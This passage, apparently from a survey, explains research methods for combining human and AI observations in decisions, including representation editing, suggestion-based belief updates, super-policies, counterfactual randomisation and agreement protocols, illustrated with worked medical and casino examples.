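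### Writing a fact into a trained network

Tucker and colleagues, who gave the example of a self-driving car that has failed to notice another car, call their problem "human-assisted decision-making". It starts from a Dec-POMDP in which several AI agents have learned policies π₁, π₂ and so on, each of which turns that agent's observation into an action. After training, a human arrives with an observation o_h. A *hybrid policy* h combines it with the first agent's observation and trained policy to produce a new action:

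a₁ = h(o_h, o₁, π₁)

The best hybrid policy earns the highest expected common payoff while the other agents keep their original policies.

The difficulty is that π₁ has no input for o_h. Tucker and colleagues get around this by changing the network's internal representation, which is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. If the network has learned to react to nearby cars, those numbers probably contain information about whether a car is nearby. The method has five steps:

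1. Train the AI agent on its task, then freeze its network.
2. Train a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the fact of interest from the representation.
3. In use, run the AI agent's observation through the early layers to get a representation z.
4. When the human states the fact s′, change z in small steps until the probe's prediction agrees with s′.
5. Run the changed representation z′ through the remaining layers to get an action.

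Each small step in the fourth stage is

z′ ← z′ − δ∇L(p(z′), s′)

where p(z′) is the probe's prediction, L is its error and δ is the step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it makes the error smaller.

This can fail if the network stores the same fact in two places. If the probe reads only one of them, the method changes that one while the later layers go on using the other. Tucker and colleagues therefore use *dropout*, which hides a random subset of the numbers from the probe at each training step, so that the probe has to learn every place where the fact appears. They also confirmed such duplication in one of their agents, where either half of the representation contained almost as much information about nearby obstacles as the whole.

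Tucker and colleagues first experimented with an image classifier that sorted pictures into ten classes with about 51% accuracy. Inserting the fact that a picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised accuracy to about 53% with a simple probe and 54% with dropout, and a two-layer probe did better still. They don't report how this compares with simply ruling out every vehicle class when the picture shows an animal.

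The gains were larger in a simulated traffic junction. When a fault hid nearby traffic from one of two cars, the cars avoided a collision in 86% of trials. Inserting the correct information about whether another car was next to the intersection raised this to over 99%.

In the last experiment, a "parent" agent searched a small grid for a "child" agent that could send messages but not move. They had developed their own code for the messages during training. When a fault gave the child the wrong location, the parent never found it. Correcting the location in the child's representation raised the success rate to nearly 80%, although nobody had decoded the messages. When the parent also couldn't see obstacles, correcting both representations raised the success rate from zero to 72%.

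Tucker and colleagues describe no human participants, and the facts they inserted were always true, but the method would treat a false report the same way. It can keep making changes until the probe's error is below 0.001, which on the usual logarithmic scale means the probe is 99.9% confident. That confidence is reasonable for a passenger who can plainly see the other car. The swelling the doctor observes is weaker evidence and should raise a belief of 50% only to 75%, so someone would have to calculate the 75% and stop the changes there. The method also needs a separate probe, with its own training data, for every fact a human might want to report.

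### Treating a suggestion as evidence

Asmar and Kochenderfer's *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022) introduces a method in which an AI agent treats a human's suggestion as an observation. It gives the example of a pilot who knows that there is another aircraft to the left when an air traffic controller suggests turning left. The pilot could obey or ignore the suggestion, but could also consider why a competent controller would make it. For example, there might be a mountain ahead.

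To use a suggestion σ this way, the AI agent needs the probability of receiving it in each state. Suppose the human has a private observation o_h and therefore a belief b_h, and someone with that belief suggests σ with probability q(σ | b_h). Adding up over everything the human might have observed gives

p(σ | s′) = Σ P(o_h | s′) × q(σ | b_h)

The AI agent can then multiply this into the ordinary POMDP update:

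b′(s′) ∝ p(σ | s′) × O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum so they add up to 1. The formula assumes that the suggestion and the AI agent's own observation are independent given the state.

For example, suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. As before, the doctor finds a swelling in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the AI agent's finding appears in 80% and 20%, and the treatment threshold is 60%. A doctor who knows only the result of the examination believes with 67% probability that a patient with a swelling is ill, and suggests treatment. Without a swelling, the probability is 25% and the doctor advises against treatment. The suggestion therefore reveals the doctor's finding, and the AI agent can multiply its odds by 3 or by 0.5:

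| AI agent's finding | Belief before the suggestion | Doctor suggests treatment | Doctor advises against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 73% | 89% | 57% |
| Absent | 14% | 33% | 8% |

The AI agent should treat only if it has a finding and the doctor suggests treatment. If it followed every suggestion, it would also treat patients at 33%, for an expected loss of 1.33 units each. If it ignored suggestions, it would treat patients at 57%, for an expected loss of 0.14 units each.

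This calculation requires knowing how often the doctor makes each observation. Asmar and Kochenderfer avoid this by having the AI agent use its own policy to work out, for each state, which action it would take if it knew that state was the true one. In their "scaled" version, the human suggests that action with probability τ and otherwise suggests one of the others at random. In their "noisy" version, the human suggests an action σ with a probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, σ)), where Q(s, σ) is the expected total reward from taking σ in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with λ in place of β.

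The shortcut treats the human as someone who knows the state but sometimes makes mistakes. With λ = 1, the doctor would suggest treatment for 88% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, so a suggestion would multiply the odds of illness by almost 19 instead of 3. An AI agent without a finding would raise its probability of illness from 14% to 76% and wrongly treat the patient. With λ = 0.4, the multiplier is almost exactly 3, and the agent decides correctly in all four cases. Therefore, λ has to reflect both how little the human knows and how carelessly they choose.

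A related problem is that the method can count the same observation more than once. It assumes that each suggestion depends only on the current state, so if the doctor suggests treatment three times because of the same swelling, the AI agent multiplies its odds by 27.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard POMDPs. In Tag, an agent chases an opponent that it can't see unless they are in the same square. In RockSample, a robot has to find out which rocks are worth sampling, using a sensor that is less reliable at a distance. The adviser was a program that knew the true state. The table counts only suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do:

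| Agent | Reward in Tag | Suggestions in Tag | Reward in RockSample | Suggestions in RockSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | −10.7 | – | 21.5 | – |
| Obeys every suggestion | −1.6 | 3.7 | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| Updates its belief (τ = 0.99) | −1.8 | 3.1 | 27.4 | 6.4 |
| Knows the true state | −1.7 | – | 28.4 | – |

When the adviser knows everything, an agent that follows every suggestion is hard to outperform. But in RockSample, the agent that updated its belief needed fewer than half as many corrections as the obedient one, because it also learned something about the rocks from each suggestion that it could use later. Even when more than half the suggestions were random, agents that updated their beliefs could still do better than without an adviser, while the obedient agent did badly. Asmar and Kochenderfer warn that the method offers no protection from a malicious adviser,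 who could push the agent's belief towards whatever states would explain the bad advice.

### Working out whether the adviser is any good

In these tests, someone had to choose a fixed value of τ or λ for the agent. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) instead makes λ part of the hidden state, so the agent has a joint belief about the world and the adviser. Five values of λ are possible, from 0 (random advice) to 10 (almost perfect advice).

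In the medical example, a surprising suggestion from the doctor is evidence about both the patient and the doctor. Suppose the AI agent has no finding, so it believes the patient is ill with probability 14%, and it considers λ = 0 and λ = 1 equally likely. The doctor then suggests treatment. A doctor with λ = 0 chooses at random and would suggest treatment half the time, while a doctor with λ = 1 would do so only 17% of the time, because the patient is probably healthy. The probability that λ = 1 therefore falls from 50% to 25%. The probability that the patient is ill rises to 30%, compared with 76% if the AI agent were sure that λ was 1.

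In simulations where the agent received advice at every step, learning λ worked almost as well as knowing it. In RockSample with a poor adviser (λ = 1), an agent that wrongly assumed λ = 5 earned 15.0, an agent without advice earned 21.6, and an agent that learned λ earned 23.6.

An adviser's reliability can also change, for example through fatigue. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested an agent that assumed a 5% chance of such a change at every step. It recovered faster when the advice got worse, but it could never become very sure of an adviser whose reliability stayed the same.

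They also let the agent decide when to ask for a suggestion. In Tag, asking a question takes a turn. An agent that assumed a good adviser (λ = 5) but had a random one asked 21.57 questions per trial and earned −15.01. The agent that learned how good its adviser was soon stopped asking. It averaged 0.33 questions per trial and earned −11.28, slightly less than the −10.77 it would have earned alone. When the adviser was almost perfect, both agents asked about three questions and earned about −7.

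In RockSample, where each question reduced the reward by 1, the learning agent never asked. Asking would have been worthwhile, since an agent that assumed λ = 5 earned 11.8 with an almost perfect adviser and 10.2 without one. But given its initial belief, the learning agent expected the first question to gain it less than the 1 it would lose, and without asking it could not find out that the adviser was good.

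In one test, the adviser did not fit the model. It could report only that the opponent was near a particular wall, and only when the agent was not near that wall. The learning agents still scored about −7.4 in Tag. The adviser in every test was a program, so the results don't show how well λ describes people.

### Using what the human would have done

In some settings, the human makes decisions anyway, and the AI agent only has to observe them. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) gives the example of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The patient decides when to turn the device on and for how long, based partly on how she feels. The device can measure her brain activity but not her feelings. Her decision may not be the best one, but it contains information that the device lacks.

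Let S be what the AI agent observes, U what only the human observes, and A the action that the human proposes. R(a) is the reward that action a would produce. Wang and colleagues define the *super-policy* as the rule that, after observing s and the proposed action a′, takes the action a with the highest value of

E[R(a) | S = s, A = a′]

The super-policy always takes the human's proposal into account, though it may overrule it. Unlike the suggestion method, it requires no theory of why the human made that proposal. For example, if patients who turn the device off would usually have done better with it on, the AI agent can use that pattern without explaining it.

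The super-policy is at least as good as the human alone and at least as good as the best policy that ignores the human. To prove this, take any s and a′. Because the super-policy picks the action with the highest expected reward, that reward is at least as high as the one from carrying out a′. It is also at least as high as the one from π*(s), the action that the best policy without the human would choose. Averaging over all s and a′ gives

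value of super-policy ≥ max(value of human's own policy, value of π*)

This is the previous section's theorem about free observations, with the proposed action as the observation. The pooled optimum remains an upper limit.

In Wang and colleagues' toy example, S and U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is 8(A − 0.5)(S − 0.2)(U − 0.3). The possible rewards are:

| S (AI agent sees) | U (human sees) | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 |
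|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

The human chooses the action that matches U, except in a proportion e of cases, when they choose the other action. Matching U works well when S is 1 and badly when S is 0. With e = 0, the human earns (2.24 + 0.96 − 0.56 − 0.24)/4 = 0.6 on average. An AI agent that ignores the human does best by choosing the action that matches S, which earns 0.4. The super-policy follows the human when S is 1 and does the opposite when S is 0. It earns (2.24 + 0.96 + 0.56 + 0.24)/4 = 1.0, which is the pooled optimum.

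For other values of e, the human earns 0.6 − 1.2e, the AI agent alone still earns 0.4, and the super-policy earns |0.7 − e| + |e − 0.3|:

| Human's error rate e | Human alone | AI agent alone | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A human who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the AI agent can reverse every proposal. When e is between 0.3 and 0.7, the proposals contain too little information about U to change the AI agent's decision, and at e = 0.5 they contain none.

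### When the proposal makes a difference

For decisions between two actions, Wang and colleagues state exactly when the super-policy is strictly better. They compare the average effect of choosing action 1 instead of action 0 when the human proposes 1 with the average effect when the human proposes 0.

The super-policy beats the best policy without the human if, in some situations that the AI agent can recognise, the human sometimes proposes each of the two actions, and which action is better on average depends on which one the human proposed. The super-policy beats the human if, in some situations, the action the human doesn't propose is better on average than the one the human proposes.

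Pooling observations beats both the human alone and the AI agent alone if there are situations in which the AI agent should reverse both proposals, as it does when S is 0 in the toy example. Wang and colleagues say such situations are also necessary, but they are not. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and a doctor proposes treatment for half of each group. Among the young, the doctor is always right, so treatment gains 1 unit for those the doctor would treat and loses 1 for the others. Among the old, treatment always loses 1. The doctor alone averages 0.5 on young patients and −0.5 on old ones, or zero overall. An AI agent that sees only age also earns zero. The super-policy follows the doctor for the young and never treats the old, so it averages 0.25 without reversing both proposals in either group.

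The super-policy also has a sequential version. At each step, it uses all of the AI agent's observations and actions so far, along with every action the human has proposed, including those the agent overruled. The same proof applies, because the AI agent could still carry out every proposal or ignore them all.

### What past records can and cannot show

To find the super-policy, the AI agent has to know how well each action works after each proposal. Past records don't show this reliably because of *unobserved confounding*, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the action and the reward. In the toy example, with e = 0 and S = 1, everyone who chose action 0 earned 0.96, because they chose it only when U was 0. An AI agent that always chose action 0 in that situation would average −0.64.

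Another difficulty is that the human's proposal and the action taken are the same in every record, so the records never show what would have happened if someone had overruled the human. Wang and colleagues fill this gap with two *proxies*, which are recorded variables that depend on U. The action must not affect one of them, W. The other, Z, may affect the reward only through the action and the other variables in the model. For deep brain stimulation, they suggest using the patient's own anxiety ratings from before the treatment as W and her medical history as Z.

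One of their simulations shows the idea. Action 1 has an average reward of 0.25 if U is 1 and −0.25 if U is 0. W is 1 for 60% of people with U = 1 and 40% of those with U = 0. The method looks for two numbers, q₁ for people with W = 1 and q₀ for the rest, whose average matches the reward of action 1 for either value of U:

0.6q₁ + 0.4q₀ = 0.25
0.4q₁ + 0.6q₀ = −0.25

The solution is q₁ = 1.25 and q₀ = −1.25. Suppose that, among the people for whom the human chose action 0, 10% have U = 1. Then W is 1 for 42% of everyone in this action-0 group, and the group's average q is 0.42 × 1.25 − 0.58 × 1.25 = −0.2. Action 1 would have earned this average for the group, although nobody in it received action 1.

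The records don't include U, so nobody can write down the two equations. Z replaces U. Among people who received action 1, the proportion with U = 1 differs between those with Z = 1 and those with Z = 0. Comparing rewards with W in each group gives two other equations with the same solution.

The estimates can be poor even when the assumptions hold. In this simulation, with 5,000 records, a policy that used neither Z nor the human fell 0.25 short of the pooled optimum. When the human's action revealed U 90% of the time, the learned super-policy reduced the average shortfall to 0.17. An exact super-policy would have reduced it to 0.05.

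The records are also least useful when the proposals are most informative. If e is 0 in the toy example, nobody with U = 1 took action 0. No analysis of the records alone can then determine how well action 0 would have worked for people with U = 1, so the AI agent cannot learn the policy that earns 1.0. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues' bound on the learning error grows when the new policy often takes actions that the human rarely took in the same circumstances.

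They applied the method to 13,011 patients whom British hospitals had assessed for intensive care in 2010 and 2011. Doctors had recommended admission for 4,934 of them. The estimated seven-day survival rate was 88.2% for a policy based only on recorded patient data and bed numbers, and 88.7% for the super-policy. The standard errors were about 0.3 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The estimates also rely on the same assumptions about proxies as the policy itself. On a second set of intensive-care records, the super-policy gave no clear benefit. A program could predict the clinicians' actions from the recorded data with over 99% accuracy, so the proposals could add little information.

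### Randomising after the human has decided

An experiment can avoid the need for proxies. In a standard randomised trial, a coin flip determines the action and nobody records what the human would have done. In 2015 Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl proposed recording the human's intention first. The experimenter interrupts the human just before they act, records the action they intended, and then chooses an action at random. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call this *counterfactual randomisation* in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

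Their example is a casino with two machines. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and the casino sets the payouts using the same two facts. The chances of winning are:

| Gambler's intention | Plays machine 0 | Plays machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 0 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 1 | 45% | 15% |

Gamblers intend to play each of two machines half the time. If they follow their inclinations, they win 15% of the time. An inspector who assigns them to machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time, and sees no reason to prefer either. (The source's text gives 15% for random assignment, but its table implies 30%.) Only someone who records the gamblers' intentions can discover that they would win 45% of the time by always doing the opposite of what they intend.

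Each entry in the casino table is the expected reward of an action given the proposed one, which is what the super-policy needs. Bareinboim and colleagues also adapt standard algorithms that learn while they act. For each intention, the adapted algorithm separately estimates how well each action works, and it favours actions that have high estimates or few trials. Its average shortfall per round, compared with the best policy that uses intentions, shrinks towards zero. In the casino, an algorithm that ignores intentions continues to fall short of that policy by at least 0.15 wins per round, or 150 wins over 1,000 rounds. Their simulation of 1,000 rounds showed the same pattern.

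The sequential version adds the human's intended action to the state of an MDP. In one example, a shop manager decides whether to restock. Carrying out the manager's intention earns 0.1 per step on average, and doing the opposite earns 0.9, so the best policy always does the opposite. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the average loss of an adapted learning algorithm again shrinks towards zero. In some problems, every algorithm that ignores intentions loses at least 0.08 per step on average, however long it learns.

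Their sequential model assumes that new hidden facts are drawn at each step. That might hold for unexpected daily events in a shop, but a swelling or a disease can last for weeks. Wang and colleagues' general model allows hidden facts to persist, although the main learning algorithm they recommend requires restrictions on how past hidden facts matter.

Randomisation can also be hard to justify. In a casino it loses the gambler a few bets, but overruling a doctor by coin flip is acceptable only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better.

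### If the human stops proposing as before

The guarantee for the super-policy assumes that the human keeps proposing actions in the same way after the AI agent takes over. This is doubtful, because a person who no longer makes the decisions may put less effort into the proposals or try to get around the AI agent.

In the toy example, suppose the AI agent has learned its policy from a human who never made errors, so it follows proposals when S is 1 and reverses them when S is 0. If the human's error rate later rises to e, the pair earns 1 − 2e. Once e exceeds 0.3, the pair earns less than the 0.4 that the AI agent could earn alone. If the proposals become random, the pair earns nothing. The AI agent would have to notice the change and learn a new policy.

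A human who tries to get around the AI agent also causes a loss. Suppose the human can also see S, notices that the AI agent reverses proposals when S is 0, and starts proposing the opposite of what they want in those cases. The human then gets the action they would have chosen alone, and the pair's average falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

A person may change their intention several times before acting. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss this version of the problem and treat only the last intention as the proposal. This settles which intention to record, but a person who expects to be interrupted may form a different last intention than one who doesn't.

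The super-policy is the AI agent's best response to a fixed human rule, so the pair may do better if the human's rule changes too. The human could propose whichever action best conveys what they have seen, as in the office-supplies game, even if they wouldn't take that action alone. Both parties would then have to learn at once, which is harder than learning from a human whose rule is fixed.

### What a proposal leaves out

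A human's choice between two actions conveys at most one bit of information, however much the human has observed, and sometimes it conveys none. In the original medical example, where 20% of patients had the disease, the doctor learned nothing from the AI agent's proposed action. The AI agent would also learn nothing from the doctor's proposed action, because the doctor's probability of disease is below the treatment threshold with or without a swelling.

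Better records or randomisation would not help here, because the proposal never contained the information. A wider choice of actions might help. If the doctor could also order a scan, and would do so only after finding a swelling, the order would tell the AI agent that the doctor had found one. Otherwise the doctor has to report something more detailed than an action, such as a probability of disease, and the AI agent can reply with its own probability.

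## Can two parties reach the pooled answer by exchanging predictions?

In the original medical example, the doctor learned nothing from the AI agent's proposed action, but could reach 75% from its estimate of 50%. One message was enough because the AI agent had only two possible observations, and each led to a different probability. If several observations lead to the same probability, the doctor learns only part of what the AI agent has seen. The doctor can then reply with a revised probability, the AI agent can revise its own, and so on. Ideally, this exchange ends at the *pooled answer*, the probability someone would give after seeing both parties' observations. In a single decision, acting on the pooled answer achieves the pooled optimum.

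### Why honest parties end up agreeing

The game theorist Robert Aumann published the basic theorem about such exchanges in 1976. It concerns two parties who report honestly and update by Bayes' rule, and it has two premises. The first is a *common prior*, meaning that both parties assigned the same probability to every combination of facts and observations before observing anything. The second is *common knowledge* of their current estimates, meaning that each party knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If both premises hold, the two estimates must be equal. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) repeats the phrase that such parties never "agree to disagree".

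The theorem doesn't explain how the estimates become common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described a process that achieves this. The parties take turns announcing their current estimates, and each learns from the other's announcements. If there are finitely many possible states, they agree after finitely many rounds, as Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) recount in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*.

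For example, suppose the doctor's examination has three possible results (A, B and C) and so does the AI agent's reading of the record (X, Y and Z). All nine combinations are equally common. Both parties know the following table, which gives the number of ill patients out of every 10 with each combination:

| | Record X | Record Y | Record Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination A | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Examination B | 1 | 5 | 8 |
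| Examination C | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The doctor has seen B and the AI agent has seen Y, so the pooled answer is 50%. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The AI agent announces 40%, because 12 of the 30 patients with Y are ill. It would also have announced 40% for X, but 80% for Z, so the doctor can rule out Z.
2. The doctor considers the 20 patients with B and either X or Y. Six of them are ill, so the doctor announces 30%. A would also have given 30%, but C would have given 60%, so the AI agent can rule out C.
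3. The AI agent considers the 20 patients with Y and either A or B. Nine are ill, so it announces 45%. X would have given 15%, so the doctor now knows that the record shows Y.
4. The doctor announces 50%. A would have given 40%, so the AI agent now knows that the examination showed B.
5. The AI agent announces 50% too.

In the third step, the AI agent raises its estimate from 40% to 45% after the doctor announces a lower one, 30%. The agent bases its new estimate on which observations could have led the doctor to announce 30%. Moving towards the doctor's estimate would have taken it further from the pooled answer.

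The process must end because there are only finitely many combinations to rule out. Once announcements no longer rule anything out, the estimates are common knowledge, and they must be equal. The AI agent would announce the same number p for every record result that is still possible. So among the patients still under consideration, a proportion p of those with each record result is ill, and therefore a proportion p of all these patients is ill. Grouping the same patients by examination result shows that this proportion is also q, the doctor's number, so p equals q.

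### How many messages agreement takes

Exact agreement could take a long time when there are many possible observations, so Aaronson studied approximate agreement. He proved that two parties with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. This means on the order of 100 bits for a gap of 10 percentage points and 10,000 for a gap of one point. The bound does not depend on how much each party knows, so it is the same for a single blood test and for a lifetime of medical records.

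Aaronson's bound assumes a common prior, which is a strong assumption for a doctor and an AI agent who have learned from different patients. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a bound for N parties who first have to arrive at a common prior. It is on the order of N²D + N⁷/(δε)² messages, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and D limits how many situations each party can tell apart. The first term covers the messages needed to reach a common prior, and it grows with the variety of things the parties can observe. Dropping the assumption therefore loses the main advantage of Aaronson's result, which is that the number of messages doesn't depend on that variety.

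### Agreement without pooling

The nine-combination example ended at the pooled answer, but some exchanges don't. Suppose the human sees one fair coin, the AI agent sees another, and the question is whether the coins differ. Each party gives a probability of 50% whatever its own coin shows, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. The pooled answer is 0% or 100%, and either party could have enabled the other to reach it by saying how its own coin landed. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with random bits and traces the general point to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis.

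Parties can also learn something from each other and still stop short of the pooled answer. Suppose the first two columns of the table are now 1, 5, 6 and 5, 1, 6. The AI agent still opens with 40%, which rules out Z, and the doctor still replies with 30%, which rules out C. But the AI agent's next estimate is 30% for either X or Y, and the doctor's remains 30% for either A or B. They settle on 30%, although only one in 10 patients with B and Y is ill.

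### Informational substitutes and complements

Two observations are *informational substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and *informational complements* if each is worth more. One measure of an observation's worth is how much it reduces the expected squared error, (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, predicting a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin gives an error of 0.25.

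| Observations | Worth of the second alone | Worth of the second given the first |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent's finding, then doctor's examination | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| One coin, then the other | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shared coin and a private bit for each party | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The first row uses the two findings from the running example, with 20% of patients ill. These findings are substitutes, while the two coins are complements.

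The third row is a counterexample from Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Both parties see the same coin, and each also sees a private bit, 0 or 1. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails. The parties predict whether the bits differ. Both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they agree immediately, although they would know the answer if they shared their bits. Their observations are substitutes overall because most of the value comes from the coin, which both have seen. Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when observations are substitutes in this sense.

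Frongillo and colleagues prove that a stronger condition, *rectangle substitutes*, is enough. It requires the observations to be substitutes within every set of cases that a conversation could leave open, such as "A or B, with X or Y". The shared-coin example does not meet this condition because the private bits are complements once both parties know that the coin landed heads.

Under the stronger condition, agreement leads to the pooled answer. When announcements no longer reveal anything, neither party's observation alone improves on the agreed estimate. If the observations are substitutes, adding the second to the first helps no more than the second would alone, so it doesn't help at all. Someone with both observations would therefore give the agreed estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarises the approximate version, in which parties who are close to agreement are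 also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything.

Whether observations are substitutes also depends on what they are used for. In the running example, the doctor's examination is worth nothing for the treatment decision without the AI agent's finding. With it, the examination is worth 0.096 units on average, because both findings appear in 12.8% of patients and treating those patients gains 0.75 units each. The two findings are therefore complements when deciding whether to treat the disease, even though they are substitutes when predicting it.

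### Calibration instead of Bayes' rule

Exact Bayesian updating requires a correct prior and can take an impractical amount of computation. Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate it, but Collina and colleagues point out that the number of probability calculations in his method grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε. They replace Bayesian rationality with a condition that can be checked against past predictions and outcomes.

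The protocol runs over many days, with a new case each day. The AI agent sees some features of the case and the human sees others. The AI agent makes the first prediction, the human replies with another, and they take turns until two consecutive predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome, and the next day begins.

Each party has to satisfy *conversation calibration*. For the AI agent, this means that the outcome must average v across all days on which it predicted v in a given round, just after the human predicted v′. For example, among patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the AI agent then replied 50%, half must turn out to be ill. The human has to meet the same condition in their own rounds, but a person who counts shared evidence twice might not. In practice, the protocol groups the other party's predictions into ranges and allows small errors.

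Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian's estimates must be right on average given the entire conversation and everything the Bayesian has observed, while conversation calibration requires this only given the round and the last two numbers. These have few enough combinations that each can occur many times. Collina and colleagues prove that Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition whatever the other party does, so the paper's results also cover Aumann's setting.

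The condition leads to agreement because every large revision has to improve accuracy. In the example above, the doctor's prediction of 30% has an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.29 on the days in question. The AI agent's reply of 50% has an error of 0.25. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 revision. If more than a fraction δ of conversations continue after a round, revisions of at least ε reduce the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most about 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

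Collina and colleagues prove that, after allowing for calibration errors, the parties' predictions come within ε of each other in at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a proportion δ of days. This requires enough days, and on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) is sufficient. The accuracy guarantee follows from the same argument. If at least a proportion δ of conversations reach round k, the average squared error by then is about k × ε²δ lower than that of either party's first prediction. A large share of conversations can therefore be long only if the exchange makes the predictions more accurate.

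These numbers are far from practical. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 2,000 rounds, and the sufficient number of days is on the order of a billion. These are worst-case figures, and the nine-combination exchange needed only five messages, but the theorem does not guarantee that a doctor could finish that quickly.

To make an existing AI model conversation-calibrated, Collina and colleagues use its ordinary output as the first prediction each day. A separate forecasting routine for each later round and range of human replies tracks past outcomes and chooses predictions that stay calibrated. This works with any model and any human. However, these routines use only past outcomes, so the AI agent consults the patient's record only for its first prediction. Its later predictions can correct the human's errors but add nothing more from the record.

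In another version, the parties exchange proposed actions instead of probabilities. They stop when each considers the other's proposal to be within ε of the best action. With a suitable calibration condition, this takes about 1/(εδ) rounds, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 100 rounds. But the parties may again agree too soon. In the original medical example, the doctor and the AI agent would both propose no treatment and stop there.

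### Competing with the best joint predictor

Conversation calibration does not solve the two-coin problem either, because both parties can predict 50% every day and remain perfectly calibrated without ever learning whether the coins differ. *Collaborative Prediction* therefore sets a stricter standard than agreement, requiring the final predictions to be about as accurate as those of the best predictor in a chosen class of predictors that use both parties' features, even though neither party sees the other's features.

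To see how exchanging predictions can lead to the pooled answer, suppose a test's correct result is 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones, but the instrument's reading is that result plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. Half the patients are ill, and the three errors are equally likely. The doctor sees only the reading, and the AI agent sees only the error. The pooled answer is the reading minus the error.

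The AI agent has no evidence about the patient, so it opens with 50%. The doctor replies with 0% for a reading of 0, 100% for a reading of 3 and 50% for a reading of 1 or 2. If the doctor says 50%, the AI agent can now use what it knows:

| Instrument error | What the AI agent can infer | Its next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reading is 1, so the patient is ill | 100% |
| 1 | The reading is 1 or 2 | 50% |
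| 2 | The reading is 2, so the patient is healthy | 0% |

If the AI agent says 50% again, the doctor knows that the error is 1 and can subtract it from the reading. The pair always reaches the right answer without the doctor seeing the instrument's error or the AI agent seeing the reading.

No formula for combining their opening predictions could give the pooled answer, because the AI agent always opens with 50%. If the doctor used only the reading, the average squared error would be about 0.17. Collina and colleagues also use an example in which one party's observation cancels noise in the other's, and they prove that interaction can be necessary even when the best predictors are all linear. The doctor and the AI agent can reach the pooled answer even though their observations aren't substitutes. Knowing the instrument's error reduces the average squared error by about 0.17 for someone who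 has the reading, but doesn't reduce it for someone who doesn't.

### The weak-learning condition

The guarantee requires a *weak-learning condition* on three classes of predictors, one that uses only the AI agent's features, one that uses only the human's, and a joint class that uses both. If any predictor in the joint class does better than the best constant prediction, then some predictor in one of the individual classes must also do better, though possibly by much less. This must hold for every distribution of cases.

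Linear predictors of bounded size meet the condition. A linear function of all the features is the sum of one function of the AI agent's features and one of the human's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the two parts must be too, and the party with those features can use that part to improve on a constant prediction. The improvement may be tiny. If C is the largest value the functions can take and the best joint predictor reduces squared error by γ, the theorem guarantees one party a reduction of γ²/(16C²). With C = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 0.0006.

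The parties also have to satisfy a stricter condition than conversation calibration, called *no conversation swap regret*. For example, on the days when the human said 30% and the AI agent replied 50%, no predictor in the AI agent's own class should have had a lower total squared error than the reply of 50%. The condition applies to both parties, so each has to keep using its own features throughout the conversation. Collina and colleagues show how to turn a standard online learning algorithm for one party's features into one that meets this condition.

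The proof that the protocol works combines the two conditions:

1. If a conversation has enough rounds, there is one in which the predictions are close to those of the previous round on most days.
2. Neither party's features can then improve those predictions by much, because each party has already used its own.
3. By the weak-learning condition, no predictor in the joint class can improve them by much either.
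4. Later rounds cannot increase the error by much, so the final predictions are nearly as good.

The parties exchange predictions for the same number of rounds every day, even if they agree early. If they stopped at different rounds on different days, the final predictions would come from several rounds, and the guarantee for each round might not hold for them together.

Neither party needs to understand the other's features. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor and a model. The doctor notices a patient's mood or smell, which is hard to encode for the model, and the model has learned from more data than a person could use. Each party has to learn only how its own features relate to the outcome, given the last prediction it heard. The length of the messages doesn't depend on the number of features.

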